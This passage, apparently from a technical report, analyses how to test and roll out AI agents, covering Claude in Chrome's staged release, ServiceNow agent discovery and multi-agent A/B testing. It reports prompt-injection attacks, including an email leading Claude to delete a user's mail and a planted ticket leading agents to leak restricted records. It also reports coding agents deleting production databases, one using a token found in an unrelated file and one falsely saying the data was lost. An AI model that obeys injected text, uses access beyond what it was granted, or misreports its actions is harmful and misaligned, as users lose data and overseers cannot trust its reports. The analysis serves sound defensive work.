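These are large effects, but the models were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), and the researchers had designed the added tools to mislead them. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found much less confusion among current, more capable agents. They called the right tool on the wrong server in 108 of 54,000 runs, or 0.2%. In a separate test of five models on 350 tasks, accuracy stayed about the same even when every distracting tool had the same name as a real one. This test always included the tools the agent needed, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to find them in a large public catalogue.

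Other evidence is mixed. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that several succeeded less often as it added irrelevant tools. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), by contrast, removing two connected services that held discussions and plans made no significant difference to agents working on software problems. But it ran each set-up only 25 times per model. By the sample-size formula used for support agents, that many runs can reliably detect a fall from 80% to about 44%, but could easily miss a moderate effect.

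An agent can also choose its tools correctly and still perform worse after a new one is added. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a related tool that they didn't need. In 1,056 cases, a model that had answered without the tool stopped answering when the tool was available. A test that checked only for wrong tool calls would have passed the model in these cases because it didn't call the tool.

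Adding an earlier tool interaction to the conversation recovered 410 of the lost answers but caused 232 new losses. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope worked better, raising the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points. However, the models then used the tool less in some cases that required it, so the instruction would also need testing.

A higher average score can hide tasks that a change has broken. *The Regression Tax* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of written guidance for agents, and counts the tasks that an addition fixes separately from those it breaks. The same method suits tools. Suppose an agent passes 800 of 1,000 tasks before a change and 820 afterwards. The change may have fixed 30 tasks and broken 10, or fixed 100 and broken 80. The average gain is the same, but the second change will annoy many more people who relied on the old behaviour.

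Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list. When they added an option from an unrelated subject, it received at most 0.1% of the probability, but the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival still shifted, typically by a factor of about 1.2 after allowing for random variation. Overall accuracy barely changed, but on questions about banking the top choice changed in 5–6% of cases, partly by chance. The experiment shows that an option can affect a choice even when it has almost no chance of being chosen. The options were text labels rather than tools, so the experiment only suggests what an agent might do.

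### What to test again

The shop's team should begin by listing which existing tools produce text that could end up in the new tool's inputs, and which could act on its answers. If the agent now has all three properties in the Rule of Two, the team should trace each route from a stranger's text to a payment, deletion or outgoing message, and try to misuse it. It should do this before the canary, because the canary traffic may not include any attackers.

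The team should also rerun the old tasks with the new tool connected, including tasks that need no tool, and look at each one whose result changed. Suppose that, of 200 old tasks, 14 newly fail and 4 newly succeed. If the tool made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Comparing the overall success rates of two separate sets of 200 tasks would be much less sensitive. It would reliably detect a fall from 80% only if the rate dropped to about 68% or lower.

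The team should also run the old version twice, to see how many results change even without the new tool. It should read what the tools return instead of relying on their error flags. In Microsoft's survey, 5,983 tool results carried no error flag, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them (59%) as describing an error. A canary that counted only flagged errors would have missed these.

The same tests are worth repeating when a tool's description, code or permissions change, and on a schedule for remote services, which may change without visible sign. Testing an agent with many tools is a lot of work, so it makes sense to give each session only the tools it needs. Eleven tools in one session form 165 triples, but splitting them into sessions of four, four and three leaves only nine. The agent also has fewer irrelevant tool descriptions in each task. The split reduces the testing needed only if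 the sessions are truly separate, since shared notes or a second agent that passes messages between them can reconnect the tools.

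## A browser given to Claude, first for 1,000 users

Giving an agent only a few tools limits risk less when one of them is a web browser, because a browser can do the work of hundreds of tools. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Claude read the page a user has open, click, type and fill in forms. Anthropic considered the extension risky from the start and released it to a small group first.

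### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date the first release to 26 August 2025, but the launch post is dated 25 August. The first users were subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

| Date | Who could use it | What else changed |
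|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | The other Max subscribers on the waitlist | Sonnet 4.5 as the default model, and work across several tabs |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approval of a whole plan at once |
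| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | A link to Claude Code, recorded workflows, and site lists for administrators |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, as a generally available product | Automatic approval of actions that pass a safety check |

It is slightly unclear whether the product is still in beta. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the last step of the rollout, but a day later *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos*, in the Spanish-language Diario TI, noted that the help centre and the Chrome Web Store still called it a beta. Anthropic's safety guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, describes the extension as available in two other Anthropic products and "in beta in the Chrome browser".

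This was a staged rollout, but a weak canary release. The users had joined a waitlist, so people without the extension were not a fair control group. The product also changed at every step. Scheduled tasks, which run when nobody may be watching, arrived three months later, so the first 1,000 users could not have found faults in them. Anthropic could have learned more by keeping the version fixed while it added users, then trying each new feature on a small group.

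### The same model with more to lose

A browser changes the risk even if the model stays the same. Claude reads pages written by strangers and acts through accounts the user has logged in to. A browser alone therefore supplies all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Anthropic adds in a November 2025 post that an attacker who gains control has many actions to choose from.

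*Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's launch post, describes one of the company's own tests, in which Claude was processing a user's inbox. One email, which appeared to come from the user's employer, contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude followed the instruction and deleted the user's emails without asking.

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a technology news site, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. Coding tasks and screen tasks differ in other ways too, so the tool may not explain the whole gap.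 Still, a team that had assessed Opus 4.6 only as a coding agent would have had little idea how vulnerable it would be to prompt injection in a browser.

### What the attack tests measured

In the tests reported at launch, Anthropic tried 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Claude worked autonomously, without the usual requests for permission, so fewer attacks might have succeeded with a careful user reading each request.

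Anthropic also reported that the safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in form fields invisible to people. It didn't say how many attempts it made. Five successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%, and if the set was that small, a true success rate as high as 19% could still produce no successes.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested with a stronger attacker, a program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Sonnet 4 as the model, the launch safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 13.8% to 10.7%, whereas in the August test they had more than halved it. Newer safeguards lowered it to 2.0%, and to 1.4% with Opus 4.5.

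Anthropic later replaced this test with a harder one. Its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes 129 browser environments that the models had not seen in training, with ten attempts in each. A program checks whether each attack worked. In the strongest safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, probes scan what Claude reads and warn it about likely injections, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before Claude takes them.

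| Model, with extended thinking | Success without safeguards | Environments with a success | Success with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

In August 2026 Anthropic added a result for Fable 5. With both layers on, 0.3% of attacks against it succeeded. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and considered them all low in severity.

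These numbers come from different tests, so they don't show a single decline from 23.6% to zero. When Anthropic reran its original evaluation on Opus 4.5 with probes, attacks succeeded 0.00% of the time, according to @IT's Japanese report *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*. A team that had kept the old test would have thought the problem was solved, but on the new test attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with probes 16.7% of the time.

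Comparisons within one test are more reliable. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026, which also used 129 environments. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was the same 31.5%. With the safeguards of the time it was 0.5%, and with auto mode two months later it was 0.08%. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, though the 0.08% is a single success in 1,290 attempts.

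Even within one test, the ranking of models needs some care. @IT reports that professional attackers wrote the new test's attacks against Opus 4.7. These attacks may work unusually well on the closely related Opus 4.8 and less well on models that differ more. Without safeguards, the older Opus 4.5 had a rate of 17.6%, which looks better than Opus 4.8's 31.5%, but the gap may be due more to the attackers' choice of target than to a difference in safety.

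The Decoder's headline for its report on the system card, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, seems too strong. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments, but even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would be compatible with attackers breaking through in 2.3% of such environments when given ten attempts. Real attackers will not draw from the same sample, and they can study the new safeguards before writing their attacks.

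An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some situations are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the average rate can be low even if attackers nearly always get through in a few tasks.

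### Why attackers may ignore a preview

None of these rates came from watching the first 1,000 users. A canary samples ordinary use, and the calculations for rare failures assume that a failure is as common during the canary as after it. That assumption is reasonable for a postal mix-up but not for an attack, because attackers can choose when to start.

Attackers have a good reason to wait for a wider release. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $5,000 to prepare, 2% of the extension's users encounter it, and each success earns the attacker $100. With 1,000 users, 20 encounter the attack. At the launch success rate of 11.2%, about two fall victim and the attacker earns about $220, far less than the attack cost to prepare. With a million users, 20,000 encounter it, and the attacker earns $28,000 even if better safeguards have cut the success rate to 1.4%. The attacker's earnings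 are about 125 times higher, although the success rate is eight times lower.

In this example, the preview was large enough to reveal the weakness. If each attack had an 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed was 91%. The preview would have revealed nothing only because nobody had a reason to attack.

An attacker with an effective method has another reason to wait. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards, so using the method on 1,000 people could ruin it before it became valuable. Some people have reasons to attack early, such as security researchers who want to be first to publish a flaw, but a company can't count on them to try what a thief would try later.

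Anthropic looked for trusted testers without safety-critical or sensitive set-ups and advised them to start with trusted sites. These precautions were responsible, but they also made attacks less likely, so the preview was a poorer guide to what would happen when less careful people used the extension on less familiar websites.

### What the preview could find

The preview was still worth running because, according to Anthropic, internal testing could not reproduce the full variety of people's requests and the sites they visit, or how malicious content appears in practice. The company's attack library now includes some attacks found by monitoring real use, but Anthropic did not say in its announcements how many, or whether any came from the first 1,000 users.

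Ordinary use is also the best way to find safeguards that block legitimate tasks. Attack tests don't reveal this problem, because a classifier that blocked every action would get a perfect score. If 1,000 users each give Claude ten tasks a week and the safeguards wrongly stop 1% of those tasks, Anthropic has 100 cases a week to study. The company also wanted to learn how people preferred to give permission, and in November it let users approve a plan once instead of approving each step.

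Adversarial testing therefore has to accompany the canary, and its results should count in the decision to widen it. Anthropic did this in November 2025, when it said improved results had informed the move to all Max subscribers. The earlier expansion is less reassuring. At launch, the company wanted to get attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Three weeks later the extension had ten times as many users, but the release notes for that step list new features and no new attack rate. Anthropic may have had better internal results by then.

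Anthropic also changed the default model during the preview, from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5, in October 2025 for speed. The November test suggests that this made little difference to security, with attack success rates of 10.8% and 11.1% under the launch safeguards. Such tests should include human testers, since Anthropic finds that they are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

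In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated on launch day his expectation that such browser extensions "cannot be built safely". The 2026 results are better than that view suggests. But Anthropic warns that the risk isn't zero, and a year without a publicised disaster would not settle whether they can be built safely if the most capable attackers had not yet taken an interest.

### Limiting what the canary can do

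Since a small group of users won't reveal how often attacks will succeed, it makes sense to limit the damage when one does. Anthropic did this from the first stage in three ways:

- **Blocked sites:** Claude could not use financial services, adult content or pirated content.
- **Permission for each site:** Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to particular websites.
- **Confirmation:** Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data.

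These limits can be more useful than a smaller canary. Suppose a hijacked session costs $1,000 if Claude can make payments and $20 if it can only edit documents. Removing payments cuts the expected loss by a factor of 50, the same as cutting the canary from 1,000 users to 20, but the company still learns from 1,000 people. Because it learns nothing about payments, allowing them later is a new release that needs its own small group, however many people already use the extension.

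The general release in August 2026 makes more sense as a change of this kind. Every paid plan had already had access for eight months, so the number of eligible users hardly changed. But Claude could now act without asking each time, if the classifier found the action safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: Claude asks before each action, the classifier checks Claude's actions, or Claude skips both approvals and automatic checks. The second is the default in the new side panel, the part of the browser window where users talk to Claude.

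Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a staged release of the panel, first to Max and Team plans and then to Pro users over the following weeks. On Enterprise plans, the extension is off until an administrator turns it on. Administrators can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, so a company can run its own canary release, for example with one department and two internal websites, before anyone uses Claude on the open web.

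Automatic checking avoids the "Always Allow" problem with confirmations, but a single attack can still get past both the probes and the classifier. If a user asks Claude to do whatever an onboarding email requires, a false instruction in that email looks like ordinary content to the probe and like the user's own request to the classifier. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both, provided that their mistakes were unrelated.

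The permissions guide requires the user's explicit permission for permanent deletions in every mode, which should stop the mailbox attack from the launch tests unless the user approves it. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about other limits. The guide prohibits purchases, while the side-panel announcement says Claude asks before making one. The safety guide says Claude asks before opening financial sites, while Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banking among the categories that may be blocked by default. An administrator whose risk assessment depends on either limit should test it on the company's own accounts and record the result with the extension version.

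Anthropic now offers a stricter option for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has a built-in browser that, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop*, does not access the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's main browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* warns that prompt injection remains possible there. But a hijacked agent would have less to steal unless the user logs in to a site or gives it private files.

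A cautious operator could use that difference to order its stages. The agent would begin in a separate browser without logins, then work in logged-in accounts on a short list of sites, with users confirming its actions, and get automatic approval last. At each stage the operator would start again with a small group of users and have testers attack the new set-up before releasing it to more people. This would be slower than Anthropic's rollout, and users would complain about the confirmations. But Claude would first act unsupervised in the email of a few hundred people rather than everyone who pays for it.

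## A new agent added to a group of agents

An agent can gain new powers without a new tool if the operator lets it call another agent. ServiceNow's Now Assist platform runs AI agents on large organisations' help-desk tickets and other internal records. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that the platform's default settings let agents find and call one another, often without administrators realising it.

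Three defaults made this possible. The language model supported "agent discovery", the platform grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. When an agent could not finish a task alone, the platform searched the team for one that could.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested this with two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello used an ordinary account, which could not read other people's tickets, to file a ticket containing a prompt injection. When the administrator used the sorting agent on that ticket, the agents copied text from a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents gave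 a user administrator rights and emailed records out of the system.

The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, so they could read the restricted ticket on behalf of the ordinary user, even though access controls stopped that user from reading it directly.

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello agrees that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but calls the discovery alarming. Costello ran the tests himself, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents. Still, the danger is real for any customer who assessed the sorting agent before someone else published the record agent. The sorting agent's own tools hadn't changed, so its owner had no obvious reason to reassess it.

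Costello recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send emails, since the attack works only when the tools run autonomously. He also recommends small, separate teams of agents. Separation limits what a hijacked agent can get others to do, though it doesn't prevent an injection.

### Whose permissions apply

Suppose the online shop has two agents. Agent A reads customers' messages and drafts replies, and agent B changes customer records when staff ask it to. The team considered A low-risk because it can't change anything, and B acceptable because only staff can give it instructions. Both assessments were reasonable until the team let A call B, which opened these routes:

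| New route | Whose permissions B uses | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's message leads A to call B, with no staff involved | B's own | A stranger changes someone else's delivery address |
| A manager asks A for a summary, and text in a message leads A to call B | The manager's | B makes a change that the manager could make but didn't request |
| A trainee asks A for a change, and A calls B | B's own | The trainee gets a change they aren't allowed to make |
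| A asks B to look up a record and uses the answer in a reply | B's own or the staff member's | A customer receives another customer's details |

In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't open the personnel database and asks an agent with access for everyone's salary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version between agents, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

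Making B use the permissions of whoever started the task would stop the trainee, but it wouldn't help the manager. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks for a summary of some invoices, a message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment system then accepts the finance agent's valid credential.

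B therefore needs information about the limits of the task as well as who started it. It should be able to do only what the task, the user and its own role all allow. If the manager may read and write records but the task is to summarize them, B may only read them.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent's authority to be traceable to a person who granted it. That would help investigators, but in Costello's test the trail would have led to a real administrator who had only wanted a ticket sorted. The operator must also be able to withdraw authority during a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when an operator stops a supervising agent, the agents working for it may keep running. Shutting down a canary version of A might therefore leave B finishing A's last request.

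*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe together. Assessing agents separately therefore cannot guarantee that they are safe together. The proof uses specially constructed agents, so it doesn't show how often separate assessments are misleading in practice.

### What happens when a cheaper agent does the reading

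Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran an experiment similar to adding an agent to a working system. They gave agents a question and a store of short fictional documents, and planted forged records among them that supported the wrong answer. Each forgery contained two clues that a careful reader could spot. In some runs a strong model read the files itself, and in others it had to rely on a sub-agent, an agent that it starts and gives part of the task.

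They used Claude Code with Opus 5 as the strong model and Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper one. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Wrong answers out of 180 | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
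| Codex, forged expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

An equally strong sub-agent caused almost no errors, so delegation itself did little harm. Even the cheaper sub-agent caused no errors in 180 questions in either product when the store contained no forgeries. An operator who added it to save money could therefore run a canary on genuine documents, see lower costs and no loss of accuracy, and release it to everyone.

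Part of the problem seems to be that the sub-agent's summary often left out the warning signs. In the Claude Code test with several forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing provenance every time it read the files itself, but only 96 of the 180 summaries mentioned it. The final answer was wrong 22% of the time when the summary mentioned the missing provenance and 64% of the time when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the same pattern didn't appear with the forged expert note.

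The paper's title overstates the result. With several forgeries, the system made far fewer errors than Haiku did alone. Some other forgeries fooled the strong model so easily that adding a weaker sub-agent could hardly increase the errors. Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed everywhere the researchers tried them, and the attack didn't work in a code repository, where the agent could easily check the facts.

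The most dependable remedy was to give the deciding agent the original document. In a simulated chain, five models that saw only a misled agent's report were wrong 96% of the time. When they also had the original document, they made no errors in 780 attempts.

An agent that only reads and summarises can cause a payment or a deletion, without having a tool for either, if another agent acts on its summaries. Lonkar suggests that an ordinary canary with split traffic may be enough for an agent of this kind. That holds if a person reads the summaries, but may not if another agent acts on them.

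### Do more agents do better work?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well groups of agents complete ordinary tasks, whereas Wang and Mannby tested resistance to false information. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group across nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, they reported to an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and checks the results. In the third, they debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion among the other agents. All had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

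On average, a group did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. An orchestrated group raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could research different questions at once. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, independent agents lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%. Groups generally helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and tended to lower performance when the single agent's success rate was above about 45%.

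Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and orchestrated groups by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, orchestrated groups 53.7%, and independent groups 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single-agent rate. In the paper's statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict success on its own.

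The effect of adding an agent also depends on how many the group already has. In groups of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while an orchestrated group using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that computing use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. However, this measure can make a large group look more efficient than it is, because an agent that does almost nothing lowers the average.

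The models in Kim and colleagues' experiment are old, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination. The exact thresholds may not hold for newer models. But the range of results is a good reason to test an added agent on the operator's own tasks rather than assume it will help.

A test of a new agent should change as little else as possible. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) points out that adding a planning agent also changes the wording of the task given to the agent that carries it out. The team should therefore also test the new wording without the planning agent.

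### The Gradient Institute's six failures and four stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider groups of agents that a single organisation controls. Their report for the Gradient Institute, which the Australian government commissioned, identifies six kinds of failure and illustrates them with invented examples:

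| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents order materials and book lorries for them |
| Poor communication | An engineering agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable", and a publicity agent tells residents to use power normally |
| Shared blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same fraud |
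| Conformity | Agents planning a product launch all adopt the first agent's preference for social media |
| Failure to anticipate other agents | One agent orders extra stock while another raises the price so much that nobody buys it |
| Conflicting goals | One agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit |

Adding an agent can increase conformity even if that agent contributes nothing new. Suppose an agent has an independent 20% chance of accepting a false claim each time a different agent repeats it. If three agents repeat the claim, the chance that it is accepted is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and a fourth raises it to 59%. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how errors spread in this way by planting a harmless "tracer" error in one agent and counting how many others adopt it. The shop could run that test with and without the new agent.

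Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing. The operator begins with simplified simulations, moves to a realistic but isolated test environment, then runs a small pilot with extra safeguards, and finally releases the system to everyone while monitoring it. The operator needs to investigate discrepancies between stages before going on. The simulated agents should have exactly the configuration they will have in use.

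A canary release fits in the pilot stage. Reid and colleagues warn that extra human oversight at this stage can hide problems between agents. For example, if ServiceNow's customers required human approval for every change to a record during a pilot, Costello's attack would probably fail during the pilot. Removing the approval later would be a new release, as with Claude in Chrome.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences from the real world. With a factor of five, two failures in 1,000 runs become an estimated rate of 1%. But zero failures multiplied by five is still zero, so it would be safer to start from the highest failure rate compatible with the results. For 300 runs without a failure, that is about 1% at 95% confidence, which the factor raises to 5%.

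### Splitting traffic between agents that share things

*Cluster-Adaptive Network A/B Testing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that A/B tests normally assume each user's result depends only on the version that user received. Google's advice to isolate the canary from the control is meant to keep this assumption true. Isolation is difficult in groups of agents because they share memory, queues and records.

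When both versions in an A/B test use the same long-term memory, one reads what the other wrote. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) warns that each version's score then depends partly on the other's entries. Agents may also use shared storage without being told it is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents in groups of four found and used one another's results within 20 steps. The experiment didn't establish that they wrote those results for others to read, but using them can distort an A/B test's scores either way.

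Shared queues and quotas can hide a fault in the canary, because the fault can also affect the control. AWS warns that when one agent exceeds a shared quota, the resulting limits can slow every agent. A canary that makes too many calls could therefore slow the control too.

Agents that share records can interfere with each other. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a repair agent that replaces a faulty program wherever it is running, while a release agent copies a service's current program to set up a canary. If the release agent reads the program before it is replaced, it could create a new copy of the fault after the repair agent has finished looking for faulty copies.

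The shop's agents might share notes about how to handle complaints. Suppose the old version resolves 80% of conversations, and the new version's own mistakes lower its rate by 4 percentage points. The new version also writes misleading notes that lower both versions' rates by up to 6 more points, in proportion to its share of traffic. When the new version handles 5% of traffic, the old one resolves 79.7% of its conversations and the new one 75.7%. At 50%, they resolve 77% and 73%. The difference is 4 points at both stages, but once the new version handles all traffic, the shop resolves only 70%, 10 points less than before.

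The shop could detect this by comparing the control with its own earlier results, provided that little else had changed. In other cases, the difference changes as the rollout grows. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) shows this in a LinkedIn test where users competed in a marketplace, and proposes statistical tests for it. A new shop agent that claimed scarce delivery slots faster might look excellent at 5% of traffic, then lose its advantage when every customer had it.

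### Keeping whole tasks together

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of users, or clusters, to a version instead of assigning each user separately. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) explains that users may then affect one another within a cluster, but not across clusters. For the shop, every agent working on a task would belong to the same release and use that release's own memory and queue. The shop would have to keep tasks that share customer records in the same cluster.

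This needs more data, because conversations in the same cluster tend to have similar results. The standard formula multiplies the required sample by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per cluster and ρ measures how similar conversations in the same cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 conversations per cluster and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would then take about 8,760 conversations (88 clusters) per version instead of 2,940.

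Running the test for longer doesn't make up for having too few clusters. If the shop has only ten regions and assigns five to each version, the most information it can get is 5 ÷ 0.02, or the equivalent of 250 independent conversations per version. At best, the smallest fall the test could reliably detect would be from 80% to about 69%. The shop would also pay for duplicate memory and queues, and it can't duplicate everything, because with two separate stock lists it could sell the last item twice.

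A simpler option is to release the new agent to one channel first. Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, the documentation for a platform that runs groups of agents, gives the example of releasing an agent to web users before telephone callers. This limits the damage if the agent fails, but callers are a poor control group for web users because they may have different problems.

### Is it affordable to reassess the whole group?

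A team that adds agents every week may reasonably object that it can't reassess the whole group each time. If any of ten agents can call any other, there are 90 possible caller-and-callee pairs and 720 possible chains of three different agents. An eleventh agent adds 20 pairs and 270 chains.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that comparing two designs that differ by one agent requires only the extra agent's marginal effect. The team can therefore run the group with and without the new agent instead of testing every member again. Testing the new agent by itself takes even less work but is less informative. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used tests of individual agents to predict how errors would spread through groups. The predicted rankings were fairly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.81 across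 ten subjects, but the predicted size of the effect could be far off. Individual tests can therefore help the team decide which combinations to examine first.

The computing for a focused test may cost little. The document searches in Wang and Mannby's experiment cost at most $0.28 each on average. At that price, running 180 questions with and without the new agent, on both honest and forged documents, would cost about $200. Writing realistic tests and checking the results would take people much longer, and agents that do longer tasks would cost more to run.

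The objection is strongest when every agent can call every other, but few groups need this. If only one of the ten existing agents can call the new one, and the new one can call no other agents, it adds one pair and nine chains of three agents. The team can then focus on what reaches that caller and on any memory the new agent shares with the others. In Now Assist, an administrator could start by making the new agent undiscoverable, and put it in a team with other agents only after testing them together.

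## Rollback after an agent has already acted

Making an agent undiscoverable or restoring its previous version stops it from doing further harm, but does not restore records it has deleted or reverse payments it has made. Two coding agents, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026, deleted databases that their users relied on. Both users had good reason to think the data was lost. It was recovered in both cases, but not by rolling back the agent.

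### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database without the permission of its user, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* A Replit spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated this, and that the company's checkpoints, which are saved earlier states of a project, had reversed the deletion. Replit now makes the agent search the company's documentation so that it gives users more accurate information.

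Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the Cursor code editor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into mismatched login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Within nine seconds, that single command deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

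PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

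In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". The command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and the data probably came from these, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. A reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* attributes the recovery to a snapshot.

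Railway's customers had no reason to count on such a recovery. In another thread on the forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked about a volume deleted through the same interface on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

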